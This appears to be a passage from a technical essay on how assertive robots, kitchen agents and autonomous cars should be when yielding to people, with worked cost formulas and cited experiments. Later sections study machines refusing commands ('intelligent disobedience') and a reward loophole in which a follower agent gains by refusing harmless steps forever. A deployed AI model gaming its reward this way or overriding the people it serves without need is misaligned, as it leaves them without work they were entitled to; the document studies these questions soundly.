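A robot that waits until every path is certainly safe may never move. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops. *Frozone* (2020) adds that the robot may also oscillate indefinitely and can still end up in a collision.

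Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Each person is 0.5 metres wide, with 0.4 metres between them and 0.5 metres between each person and the nearer wall. The robot is 0.6 metres wide. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles that will not adapt expects both to keep walking straight, so it finds no gap wide enough. But if each person moves 15 centimetres towards the nearer wall, as people routinely do for each other, the middle gap grows to 0.7 metres and the robot fits.

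Uncertainty makes freezing more likely. The further ahead the planner predicts, the less certain each person's position becomes, until the areas people might occupy fill the corridor. Better predictions would shrink those areas, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that even a robot with perfect knowledge of everyone's path can freeze if it has no model of cooperation. In the corridor example, the planner found no way through even though its predictions were exact.

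To avoid freezing, the *Frozone* robot predicts where pedestrians are going, works out the zone in which it might freeze, and steers around that zone. This suits an open square better than a corridor, where there may be no way round.

The other remedy is to plan for the robot and the people together. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, writes the probability of a pair of paths as

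$$p(f^R, f) \propto \psi(f^R, f)\,p(f^R)\,p(f)$$

where $f^R$ is the robot's path and $f$ is the person's. The last two terms give the probability of each path considered separately. The term $\psi$ is close to 0 if the paths collide and close to 1 if they stay apart. The robot finds the most probable pair and follows its own half.

In a simple version, a robot and a person meet head-on. Considered separately, the robot would go straight with probability 0.8 and the person with probability 0.6, and each would otherwise step aside.

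| Robot | Person | Probability without $\psi$ | $\psi$ | Probability with $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.48 | 0 | 0% |
| Straight | Steps aside | 0.32 | 1 | 62% |
| Steps aside | Straight | 0.12 | 1 | 23% |
| Steps aside | Steps aside | 0.08 | 1 | 15% |

The robot goes straight and predicts that the person will step aside. If the person would go straight with probability 0.95 instead, the robot steps aside in the most probable pair of actions (79%). The robot's assertiveness depends on its estimate of the person's flexibility, Trautman's term for willingness to change course. The robot moves too aggressively if it overestimates the person's cooperation and too cautiously if it underestimates it.

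Trautman cites an earlier experiment in which planners that modelled people and robots independently were three times less safe than joint planners, at densities of 0.1 to 0.7 people per square metre. But joint planning can take a lot of computation. With five people and ten time steps, covering the possible paths by sampling takes on the order of $2^{100}$ samples. His method represents families of paths, such as passing someone on the left or right, which reduces the number to the order of $2^5$, or 32.

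A joint model can still be wrong about a particular person. Someone looking at a phone may not step aside, even if most people would.

### Planning around a driver's reaction

In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues proposed a planner that chooses a car's actions partly for their effect on other drivers. For each possible action $a$, it predicts the driver's best response $h(a)$ and then picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a R\big(a, h(a)\big)$$

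where $R$ is the car's reward. To predict the response, they estimated what drivers care about from examples of human driving. In their simulations, the car could merge in front of a driver to slow them down, or back up slightly at a junction to get them to go first. The same planner can therefore use its influence to insist or to yield, much like the kitchen agents that learned to influence people.

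The danger is that $h(a)$ may be wrong. Suppose a car merges 20 metres ahead of a driver who is going 5 metres per second faster. Once the driver reacts, they brake at 3 metres per second squared.

| Driver's reaction | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| Brakes after 1 second | 10.8 metres |
| Brakes after 3 seconds | 0.8 metres |
| Doesn't brake | Collision after 4 seconds |

A planner that predicts only the first reaction rates this merge as comfortable, but a driver who glances down for an extra two seconds uses up almost the whole gap. The planner therefore also needs to check whether the car could, for example, speed up or leave the lane if the driver didn't react.

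#### Testing whether a driver will yield

A car can also test other drivers before it commits to merging. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a car on a ramp speeds up and observes how the cars on the main road respond. In one simulation, the driver behind the gap accelerated half a second after the car did, to keep it out. The car raised its estimate of that driver's aggressiveness and merged ahead of a more conservative driver further back. In a second simulation, the driver behind the gap was conservative, and the car merged ahead of that driver.

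Both drivers were simulated, and the researchers had set each one's style in advance, so the test shows that the method can recover styles built into a simulation. A real driver might speed up for another reason, perhaps to let the car merge behind them.

*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (Knaup, D'sa and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that can test how other drivers will respond. Like the table-carrying robot that estimated a person's adaptability, the car updates its estimate of each driver as they respond. Many planners do this but assume, while planning, that the estimate will stay the same, so they assign no value to learning more about the driver. This planner predicts how each action would change the estimate, so it can accept a small delay to find out who will yield.

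The tests used small F1-Tenth model cars, some of which people controlled. These people could react in ways that no programmed driver would, but they did not risk being hurt, so they may have been less willing to give way than they would be on a motorway.

A test can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a car that tests another driver by making small, limited-risk movements. The driver takes these to mean that the car is committed to crossing first, and yields. The car then has evidence that the driver gives way under pressure, but not that they would have done so without it.

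Some methods only watch. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, estimate the probability that a driver will yield to a lane change and pass it to a reinforcement learning policy. One of their clues is an angle meant to show how much the driver cares about others:

$$\varphi = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{distance the automated car moved}}{\text{distance the other car moved}}\right)$$

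If both cars move 2 metres, the angle is 45°. If the other car moves only 1 metre, the angle rises to 63°, and that car's driver looks more considerate. But a driver who slows down for a lorry gets the same angle as one who slows down to make room. The method also uses the distance between the cars and their relative speed and acceleration, which may help distinguish the two cases.

### Pulling self-play towards human driving

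On roads, as in kitchens, copies of a policy trained by self-play can settle on conventions that people don't follow. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Designers can add rewards for good manners, but this takes a lot of tuning. An earlier system, GIGAFLOW, needed nine reward terms.

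Training a car this way may also discourage it from waiting. Cornelisse and colleagues used a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 for each tenth of a second. Waiting two seconds for another car therefore reduces the value of reaching the destination by 18%, which favors squeezing through a gap instead.

The alternative is to penalise the policy for departing from a *human reference policy*, a model that has learned from recorded driving. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $h$ is the reference policy's probability for an action and $\pi$ is the trained policy's, there are two versions:

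$$\sum h \log\frac{h}{\pi} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum \pi \log\frac{\pi}{h}$$

Cornelisse and colleagues use the first, and *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the second. The choice matters for yielding. Suppose people at some junction yield 70% of the time and go first the other 30%.

| How often the policy yields | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
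| 50% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 2.62 | 1.14 |
| Never | No limit | 1.20 |

The first version heavily penalises a policy that stops doing something people often do. The second gives a smaller penalty to a policy that never yields, since people also go first fairly often. Its largest penalties are for actions that people almost never take, such as swerving onto the pavement. With either version, the policy can still yield less than people do if the reward for going first is large enough.

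#### A large reference model

SPACER uses a large imitation model as its reference. During training, this model receives the whole scene, while the policy's input covers only what is within 50 metres and the policy has no memory. Chang and colleagues trained the policy on 10,000 short traffic scenes from a dataset published by Waymo, a robotaxi company. They scored how closely its movements matched recorded driving, with higher scores meaning a closer match.

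| Method | Overall realism | Speed and acceleration | Interaction with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 0.327 | 0.751 |
| SPACER | 0.741 | 0.411 | 0.779 |
| Best imitation model | 0.766 | 0.490 | 0.792 |

SPACER narrowed the gap with the imitation model it used as a reference, and ran nearly ten times as fast. It improved most in how cars speed up and slow down, and less in the interaction score, which is the measure most closely related to giving way.

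Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy for each action that the reference considered likely. Without the KL penalty, this didn't improve realism (0.69, compared with 0.70 for the task reward alone). The KL penalty raised it to 0.73. At most moments, a good driver has several reasonable choices. A reward for likely actions favours the most common one, while the KL penalty also keeps the others in use.

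#### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested how little human data would be enough. They cloned drivers from as little as 10 minutes of recordings and used each clone as a reference during 20 billion steps of self-play, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The recordings came from expert drivers driving Waymo's own cars, who may be more considerate than the average driver.

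The clones drove poorly. The one trained on 30 minutes of data reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes, but it was still useful as a reference. The table compares policies in recorded traffic, where a collision counts as at-fault if the policy's car drove into a vehicle in front of it.

| Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Arrived without either problem |
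|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human data | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

The last column counts collisions of any kind. Human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more often, so the share of clean arrivals barely changed.

Collisions also became less severe. In 23.3% of the self-play policy's at-fault collisions, the impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% after human data was added. The exact figures need checking, because the paper gives an average change of 2.10 metres per second for the self-play policy, but its published shares of collisions above 5 and 15 miles per hour imply an average of at least 2.4.

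Cornelisse and colleagues report, based on videos, that the policies with human data kept longer distances, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions, but they didn't count how often. The clearest related measure is drive time, which averaged 6.4 seconds for these policies and 3.8 seconds for the self-play policy. Some of the extra time may come from yielding, but the self-play policy also drove very fast.

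The remaining problems are worst where cars most need to give way. In the 200 test scenes where the car's path crossed the most other paths, the at-fault collision rate rose from about 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8% for the policies trained with human data. Cornelisse and colleagues think this is because such encounters are rare in training. Their scenes last only nine seconds, and in many of them nobody has to yield.

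### Why recorded traffic can't test yielding

In a *replay test*, the policy drives one car and every other road user repeats its recorded movements without reacting to the policy's car. Suppose the recording shows a driver waiting at a junction from second 3 to second 5 to let someone through. In the replay, that driver waits for the same two seconds whether or not the policy's car is there. If the policy's car arrives at second 5, the driver sets off into its path, because the recorded wait was for someone else.

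This distorts the results in several ways:

- An assertive car gets the blame for collisions that a real driver would have prevented by braking.
- A cautious car that stops where the original driver kept going can be hit from behind. Counting only at-fault collisions removes most of these cases.
- A car that edges forward to ask for space never receives any, so the test can't show whether people would have let it in.
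- A car that always yields looks good because nobody takes advantage of it.

When a policy is tested by replaying recorded traffic, the recorded drivers can't choose to give way to its car, so whenever they arrive first or at the same time, the policy has to yield or crash. Its yield rate in replay therefore doesn't measure how deferential the policy is.

A policy can also learn to exploit this predictability. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly in recorded traffic. These policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% in that traffic, but collided in 0.8–1.2% of cases when copies of the same policy drove all the cars.

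They also tested their main policies with simple programmed drivers that follow the centre of their lane and slow down to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Here are the at-fault collision rates in the 200 difficult scenes.

| Human data used in training | Recorded traffic | Traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
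| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The benefit of human data is smaller when traffic reacts, and with 3 hours of data it almost disappears. The margins of error are about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, so the differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. Still, human data probably helps in replay partly because it produces driving that suits traffic that never brakes. The programmed drivers aren't a full substitute for people either, since they brake for a car in front but don't negotiate over who crosses first.

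The realism score has a related weakness because it also compares behaviour with a recording. Chang and colleagues give an example in which the recorded car turned into a car park, and a simulated car that safely drove straight on got a low score. By the same logic, a simulated car could lose points for yielding where the recorded driver went first.

Chang and colleagues propose using SPACER cars as the surrounding traffic when testing other driving software. They scored 38 planners in traffic made up of SPACER cars, cars driven by the imitation model, or replayed cars. The scores with SPACER cars agreed less with the replay scores than the scores with the imitation model did. They take this as a sign that SPACER cars react more. It could also mean that the cars react in unrealistic ways, and only a comparison with real drivers would settle that.

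#### Tests with real drivers

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) reports an experiment in a driving simulator, where people could react without putting anyone in danger. In it, 50 licensed drivers from New York met automated cars at a four-way junction with yield signs. One car never yielded, even when the person had right of way. The other used a network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide whether to go. The first car is like the scripted partner that never moves, and using both lets researchers compare how people respond to a car that never yields and to one that drives more like an ordinary driver.

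*TGLD* (2025) describes a similar experiment on lane changes. When the automated car signalled, people decided whether to let it in, and after each encounter they pulled over to fill in a questionnaire about trust. The researchers therefore had both a decision and an opinion for every encounter, which replay can't provide.

Simulator results can be hard to interpret because collisions are rare. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), people merged on a simulated motorway with each other and with automated cars. People collided less often with each other than with automated cars, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The car already on the motorway usually stayed in front, so an automated car's yield rate in such a test depends heavily on which lane it starts in.

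### Robotaxis on public roads

Human drivers react to robotaxis and can learn what to expect from them. If a robotaxi always stops when someone cuts in, other drivers have a reason to cut in. Stopping may also hold up drivers behind the robotaxi who have no part in the encounter.

Waymo has said that it made its cars more assertive. In late 2025, one of its product managers told the Wall Street Journal that this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco's busy traffic.

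In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. Waymo issued a software recall that December. The investigation concerned the law requiring cars to wait for stopped school buses, not assertiveness in general or encounters where either side might reasonably go first. A designer who makes a car more assertive therefore has to retest the situations where it must always give way, as well as those where it used to hesitate too long.

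## Choosing how assertive the agent should be

The same rule can set the balance for a kitchen agent and for a car, because what separates them is the cost of a mistake. Let $h$ be the chance that the person goes. If both go, they lose $C$. If the agent yields to a person who goes, it loses $w$, and if both yield, they lose $s$. Treat going as free when the person yields. Going then costs $hC$ on average and yielding costs $hw + (1-h)s$, so for $C$ above $w$, going is better when

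$$h < \frac{s}{C - w + s}$$

Suppose $w = 1$ and $s = 2$. If the penalty for a collision in the kitchen is 3, the threshold is 0.5, so the agent should go whenever the person is more likely than not to yield. If the penalty for a car crash is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.002. A car among drivers who yield 99% of the time should still wait, because $h$ is 0.01, five times the threshold.

The two designers also need very different amounts of evidence. If a person has yielded five times in a row, $h$ is probably below 0.5, since someone who went half the time would produce that streak only 3% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that $h$ is below 0.002 takes about 1,500 encounters in which nobody went. Lowering $C$ is usually easier than collecting that much evidence. A car that creeps forward slowly enough to stop in time risks a hard stop instead of a crash, and with $C = 5$ the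 threshold rises to 0.33.

Going carries a penalty even when the person yields, because the person has to wait. If that penalty is $g$, the threshold becomes $(s-g)/(C-w+s-g)$. Leaving $g$ out gives the person's time no weight. In the kitchen example, counting the person's one lost step lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33.

### Working through the list

For each contested encounter on the map, the designer first checks whether a law or a safety rule already settles who goes. If none does, the designer estimates the costs, in lost steps or any other common unit, and then $h$. The costs below are illustrative and leave out $g$.

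| Encounter | $C$ | $w$ | $s$ | Go if $h$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-cell passage | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Finished soup, with other work waiting | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0.63 |
| Hospital corridor with a frail patient | 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Road junction | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.002 |

The soup has the highest threshold because soup that nobody collects wastes more time than a second trip for a dish.

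The estimate of $h$ should come from games between two people, or between a person and an agent that goes about half the time. Games with an agent that always insists make the estimate too low, because people learn to wait for that agent. The low estimate then seems to justify insisting.

### Reasons to insist and reasons to yield

Most reasons for the agent to go first raise $w$, which is what it loses by yielding to a person who goes. If the game is about to end and losing one step would leave a soup undelivered, $w$ may exceed $C$, and the agent should then go whatever $h$ is. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case of urgency, in which a nurse robot ignores one patient's request for water because another patient is showing signs of cardiac arrest.

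A mistake by the person also raises $w$ if the agent can prevent it. Suppose the person is about to carry an onion to a full pot, which would waste 5 steps, and the agent can prevent this by refusing to yield. If the agent is certain that the person is making this mistake, $w$ rises from 1 to 6 and the agent should insist. If it is only 20% sure, because the person may be taking the onion somewhere else, $w$ rises to 2 and the threshold in the passage is 0.67, so the agent should still yield to a person who will probably go.

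Better information justifies an agent's insistence only if the agent has it. Rachum and colleagues point out that two players would both gain from a convention in which the player with worse estimates always yields. Their agents never learned this convention, so a designer may have to build it in.

The person's right to decide doesn't fit into the formula. In one of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a robot won't fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. The owner may be entitled to the beer even if the robot is right about the harm. A designer can treat such choices as settled in advance, like the encounters that a law decides, and apply the cost rule only to the rest.

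### The guide dog

It is hard to choose how assertive a guide dog should be, because a good one obeys almost every command but sometimes has to refuse. *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, a history of dog training in 1930s America, contrasts guide dogs with protection dogs, whose trainers demanded complete subservience. The Seeing Eye, an American guide dog school, called the ability to refuse a dangerous command "intelligent disobedience".

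The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* describes how a handler and guide dog cross a street. The handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn into the crossing or run the light, and stays put until it is safe. The handler decides where and when to cross, and the dog can only refuse to go.

When the stakes are high, the cost rule favours whichever player wants to stop, so it makes this dog assertive and a car deferential. The dog's plan is to stand still. If the handler pushes on and the dog resists, they lose perhaps 3, but if the dog gives way and the handler steps in front of a car, they lose 1,000. Here $w$ is far above $C$, so the dog should insist however hard the handler pushes.

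But suppose the dog is unsure whether a car is coming. With these numbers, refusing a determined handler is worthwhile at any risk above 0.3%, and a dog that followed that policy might never cross a busy road. This is because the calculation includes a penalty of one tug on the harness for each refusal but no penalty for failing to arrive.

In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) study this problem with a leader who proposes steps and a follower who obeys or refuses. Only the follower can tell which of the steps that don't reach the goal are harmful. If the follower refuses, nothing changes. The follower earns 1 point for refusing a harmful step and loses 1 for refusing a harmless one or obeying a harmful one. Obeying a harmless step earns nothing, even if it reaches the goal.

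This reward has a loophole that Hornig and Mirsky call a *safety trap*, a group of states from which no harmless step leads to the goal. The follower can stay in a trap forever, collecting a point for every harmful proposal. They argue that when the goal is reachable, a leader can avoid the traps by persistently proposing steps towards it, since the follower then loses a point for each refusal. This requires the leader to plan well.

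A designer could instead give no reward for a correct refusal. The follower would still do better by refusing harmful steps (0 against −1), but would no longer gain from the trap. A penalty for each step would give it a reason to reach the goal, as long as the penalty is small enough. At 0.01 per step, a 400-step game loses the follower 4 points, so it would do better to obey a harmful command early, which ends the game and loses it 1 point. Hornig and Mirsky also assume that the surroundings never change and that the follower knows exactly which steps are harmful, and neither is true at a road crossing.

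An agent can suggest an alternative to an instruction instead of refusing it. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. The robot proposes another route before they get there. To do this, it has to infer the handler's plan, check it against the handler's goal and safety, and then choose whether to suggest, ask or override.

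#### What handlers think of refusal

Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017), in *She's a dog at the end of the day*, interviewed 63 guide dog owners in the UK by telephone. Owners praised safe behaviour in traffic most when asked for a time their dog had pleased them. One owner had twice told her dog to go forward, and the dog refused because a car was indicating. The owners also valued obedience highly, and some disliked dogs that chose the route. One said of his dog, "he takes it upon himself to know where we're going, I'd rather he didn't".

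So owners can welcome a refusal in traffic but resent one at a street corner, which is another reason to set assertiveness separately for each kind of encounter. The interviews don't show how many mistaken refusals an owner would put up with.

#### Who can overrule a refusal

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine should give its reasons when it refuses a command, and that the reason should determine whether the user can overrule it. In their scheme, a user who accepts liability can overrule a refusal made for the user's own safety or because the command is illegal or unethical. The user can't overrule a refusal that protects other people. If the machine refuses in order to protect itself or save time, the user can overrule it only in an emergency.

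The scheme gives no clear answer for the guide dog. It allows users to accept risks to themselves, but Slavkovik and colleagues also list the guide dog among the cases where the person should have no choice. The two views are compatible if the person has to know the risk before accepting it, since a handler who can't see the car hasn't accepted the risk. A robot that can talk could name the danger before accepting an override, but an encounter in a one-cell passage would end before it could finish the warning.

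### Building the balance into training

The most direct method is to penalise the agent for collisions. Suppose it loses $c$ points whenever it bumps into the person, and delivering a soup worth 20 points usually involves two bumps. At $c = 10$, the penalties cancel the reward, and the agent does just as well by standing in a corner. If the person would deliver some soup without the agent's help, standing in the corner scores better at some lower penalties too.

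Such a penalty also doesn't apply when the agent stands in the passage and the person bumps into it. Penalising the agent for the person's failed moves fixes this, but may teach it to avoid shared cells altogether. Mirsky describes a similar problem in hospitals, where a delivery robot that automatically moves away from people is no use to nurses who walk up to it to take medicines.

In self-play, neither penalty can move the average yield rate away from 50%. To change it, the designer needs to train the agent with a partner that behaves differently, such as a model of a human.

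A designer who doesn't know the right penalty can train the agent for a range of penalties. In each training game, the agent receives an assertiveness value $z$ between 0 and 1 as part of its input, and the penalty for blocking is $b(1-z)$, where $b$ is the largest penalty. At $z = 1$, there is no penalty for blocking. After training, the designer picks a value of $z$ without retraining the agent. McDonald and Gonzalez used the same idea when they let people adjust an agent's rewards for particular jobs.

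The agent may learn to ignore $z$, though, especially if its training partners rarely contest anything. If it yields in 70% of matched test encounters at $z = 0.2$ and 68% at $z = 0.8$, the setting has almost no effect. Setting $z = 0.5$ also doesn't necessarily produce a yield rate of 50%, so the designer has to measure the rate at several values of $z$.

A written description of the desired behaviour could replace the number. The system in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* accepts such descriptions, and its developers tested them on a robot arm that turns and aligns a box. A language model rated how well the movements matched the descriptions, with average ratings of about 4 out of 5. In the Overcooked tests, the system worked with clones of people and was compared mainly on score, so there is no evidence yet that an instruction like "let the other player through" would work. The effect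 of a description may also fade, because it sets only the system's starting point, and in some configurations the system writes new descriptions for itself every few steps.

### Rules, waiting times and signals

A fixed priority rule is easier to check than learned behaviour. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) describes encounters and how the robot should behave in each. For example, the robot should wait outside a narrow doorway if the person gets there first, and at a crossing where both have stopped, it should go if the person waves it on.

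A rule that always favours the person can waste a lot of time. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes a simulated robot at a doorway too narrow for a robot and a person to pass through together. The robot kept backing away until the doorway was free, even though the simulated person was supposed to be cooperative.

The person may also find it hard to tell what a yielding robot is doing. In *Human-Aware Navigation Planner for Diverse Human-Robot Contexts* (2021), a simulated robot backed out of a narrow corridor and waited at the side until the person had passed. When it switched between planning methods, it tried several directions in turn and its speed oscillated, which someone walking towards it could take for indecision.

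Priority rules also have to cover ties. "Whoever carries soup goes first" fails when both players carry soup or neither does. A full order, such as soup before dishes before onions, still leaves a tie in a third of encounters if each player is equally likely to carry any of the three. The designer therefore needs a tiebreaker, such as letting the person go first.

Random waiting times can break ties without a rule. If both players wait between 1 and 4 steps at random, they choose the same wait a quarter of the time, and the shorter wait averages 1.9 steps. With 1 to 8 steps, ties fall to one in eight, but the average shorter wait rises to 3.2 steps. A person may also see the agent pause, assume it is yielding, and step forward just as it starts to move.

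The agent can also break a deadlock by picking a side and committing to it. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) tested this with a robot and a person heading straight at each other. Without a preferred side, the robot still broke the deadlock every time, going left about as often as right. A built-in preference made it choose faster, but where people habitually pass on the other side, it can quickly commit to the wrong one.

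#### Showing the person what comes next

Showing people the agent's next moves helps them avoid it without changing the agent. Wang and colleagues showed one group random predictions, which didn't raise scores, so the benefit came from the predictions being informative. That group still rated the random predictions 3 to 4 out of 7 on average, so people may not notice when a display is useless.

The agents were also harder to predict with real people than with test programs in 7 of 10 combinations of agent and kitchen. In the worst case, the share of correctly predicted actions fell from 76% to 60%. At that rate, all three arrows on the screen would be right only 22% of the time if errors were independent. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could also manipulate the display to mislead people.

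Even with an accurate display, the person may have to do all the yielding. In one example, the self-play agent takes the lower route even though the person is standing in it, and the arrows only give the person time to move. The team's score may rise while the person's share of the waiting stays the same or grows.

#### Letting the user choose

People enjoyed McDonald and Gonzalez's agent more when they could adjust it, and an assertiveness control could work the same way. The user has to set it beforehand, since a contested encounter ends too quickly for anyone to adjust it. The danger is that an assertive agent benefits its user by making other people wait. The user can have the full range of settings in a private kitchen for two, but Slavkovik and colleagues' distinction suggests a limit in a hospital corridor, because patients who meet the robot haven't agreed to the user's choice.

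### Yielding to stubborn people and leading compliant ones

An agent can also adjust to each person by becoming less assertive as they become more assertive. Schneider, Straky and colleagues (2024), in *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning*, designed such a rule for a robot that accompanies patients through a hospital. The person and the robot move together, and a sensor measures how hard the person pushes. The robot gives up more of its own plan as the person becomes more stubborn, and sets the direction if the person doesn't resist.

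The robot estimates stubbornness $x$, from 0 to 1, by multiplying the force of the push by a measure of how closely its own movement matches what the person last asked for. It then calculates

$$I = -2 + 3x + U_{\text{loss}}$$

where $U_{\text{loss}}$ is the share of its own plan that the robot is already giving up. A person who keeps pushing hard after the robot has given in completely gets the highest value, 2. The robot averages $I$ over several steps, and the average determines how much it gives up next.

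In a simulation, the pair walk down a corridor and the person wants to avoid a puddle. The person pushes sideways with 3 newtons, then 4, then 5, and the estimate of $x$ settles at about 0.33, 0.44 and 0.5 respectively. At 5 newtons, the robot has given up about half of its plan, and the pair move about half a metre to the side. The robot is following its own plan again less than two seconds after the person stops pushing.

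Schneider and colleagues assume that a person is more stubborn when the robot's movement differs from what that person wants, but their formula lowers the estimate $x$ in that case. A person whom the robot ignores therefore counts as less stubborn than one who pushes equally hard and gets their way. The researchers leave checking the model against real people to later work.

The rule is close to what the cost rule recommends when an agent estimates $h$ separately for each person, and both have the same weakness. Someone who always goes has an $h$ near 1, so the agent always yields to them. A person who notices this can push at every doorway, even when they aren't in a hurry. The agent also goes ahead of considerate people and frail people who can't push hard. The simulation couldn't show this, because its pushes followed a fixed schedule and didn't depend on how the robot reacted.

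In the one-cell passage with $h = 0.9$, an agent that stands up to such a person by going loses 2.7 steps on average, while one that yields loses 1.1, so each show of firmness loses an extra 1.6 steps. This is worthwhile only if the person changes their behaviour afterwards, and on a road the attempt could kill someone.

It is safer to make pushing less useful. The agent can use one value of $h$ for everyone in encounters where a collision does little harm. In other encounters, it can give priority based on need, so that a person with a finished soup goes first but one who is merely insistent doesn't. If the person still won't move, the agent backs out after a few steps, so a determined person can still get their way but has to wait each time.

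### An acceptance test for one kitchen agent

Suppose a designer is testing an agent in Coordination Ring, the narrow loop where players meet head-on. The designer first runs it with the scripted partners. The agent should enter the passage promptly when its partner always backs out, and leave within, say, 4 steps when its partner never moves. The designer then recruits 20 people who haven't played with the agent. Each person plays five 400-step games with it and five with the agent it would replace, in random order.

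The thresholds below are illustrative. A designer should set their own before seeing any results.

| Measure | Illustrative threshold | What to change if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved encounters | At most 5% overall, and at most 20% for any one person | If both keep advancing, add training partners that don't yield and limit how long the agent insists. If both hold back, add a tie-breaking rule |
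| Blocked time | The person loses at most 5% of their steps | Lower the assertiveness value, or add a priority rule for the encounter that wastes the most time |
| Team score | At least 90% of the old agent's score with people | Look for idling or needless detours, then reduce the blocking penalty or let the agent go first when it has the greater need |
| Partner ratings | Average agreement of at most 2.5 out of 5 with "The agent frequently got in my way", and at least 15 of 20 people prefer it to the old agent | Read the comments. Display the agent's next moves if people couldn't predict it, and stop it taking over jobs they had started |

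The limit for each person matters because an average can hide the agent's complete failure with one person. If 20 people have 20 encounters each and one of them never gets past the agent, the overall unresolved share is still only 5%. The threshold of 15 out of 20 makes the new agent unlikely to pass by chance. If people had no preference, at least 12 would choose it a quarter of the time, but at least 15 would do so only 2% of the time.

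The log of 40 encounters described earlier would fail the first two measures, because 10% of encounters were unresolved and the person lost 5.4% of their steps (214 of 4,000). If the person had lost 5 steps instead of 25 in each of the four stalemates, the total would have been 134 steps, or 3.4%. Limiting how long the agent insists might be enough to achieve that reduction without making the agent more deferential everywhere.

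After any change, the designer has to repeat the whole test with new people, since the first group has learned how to handle the old version. Sometimes any assertiveness value high enough to reach the required score also pushes blocked time over its limit. The designer then has to go back to the list of encounters and set the agent to insist in some and yield in others.
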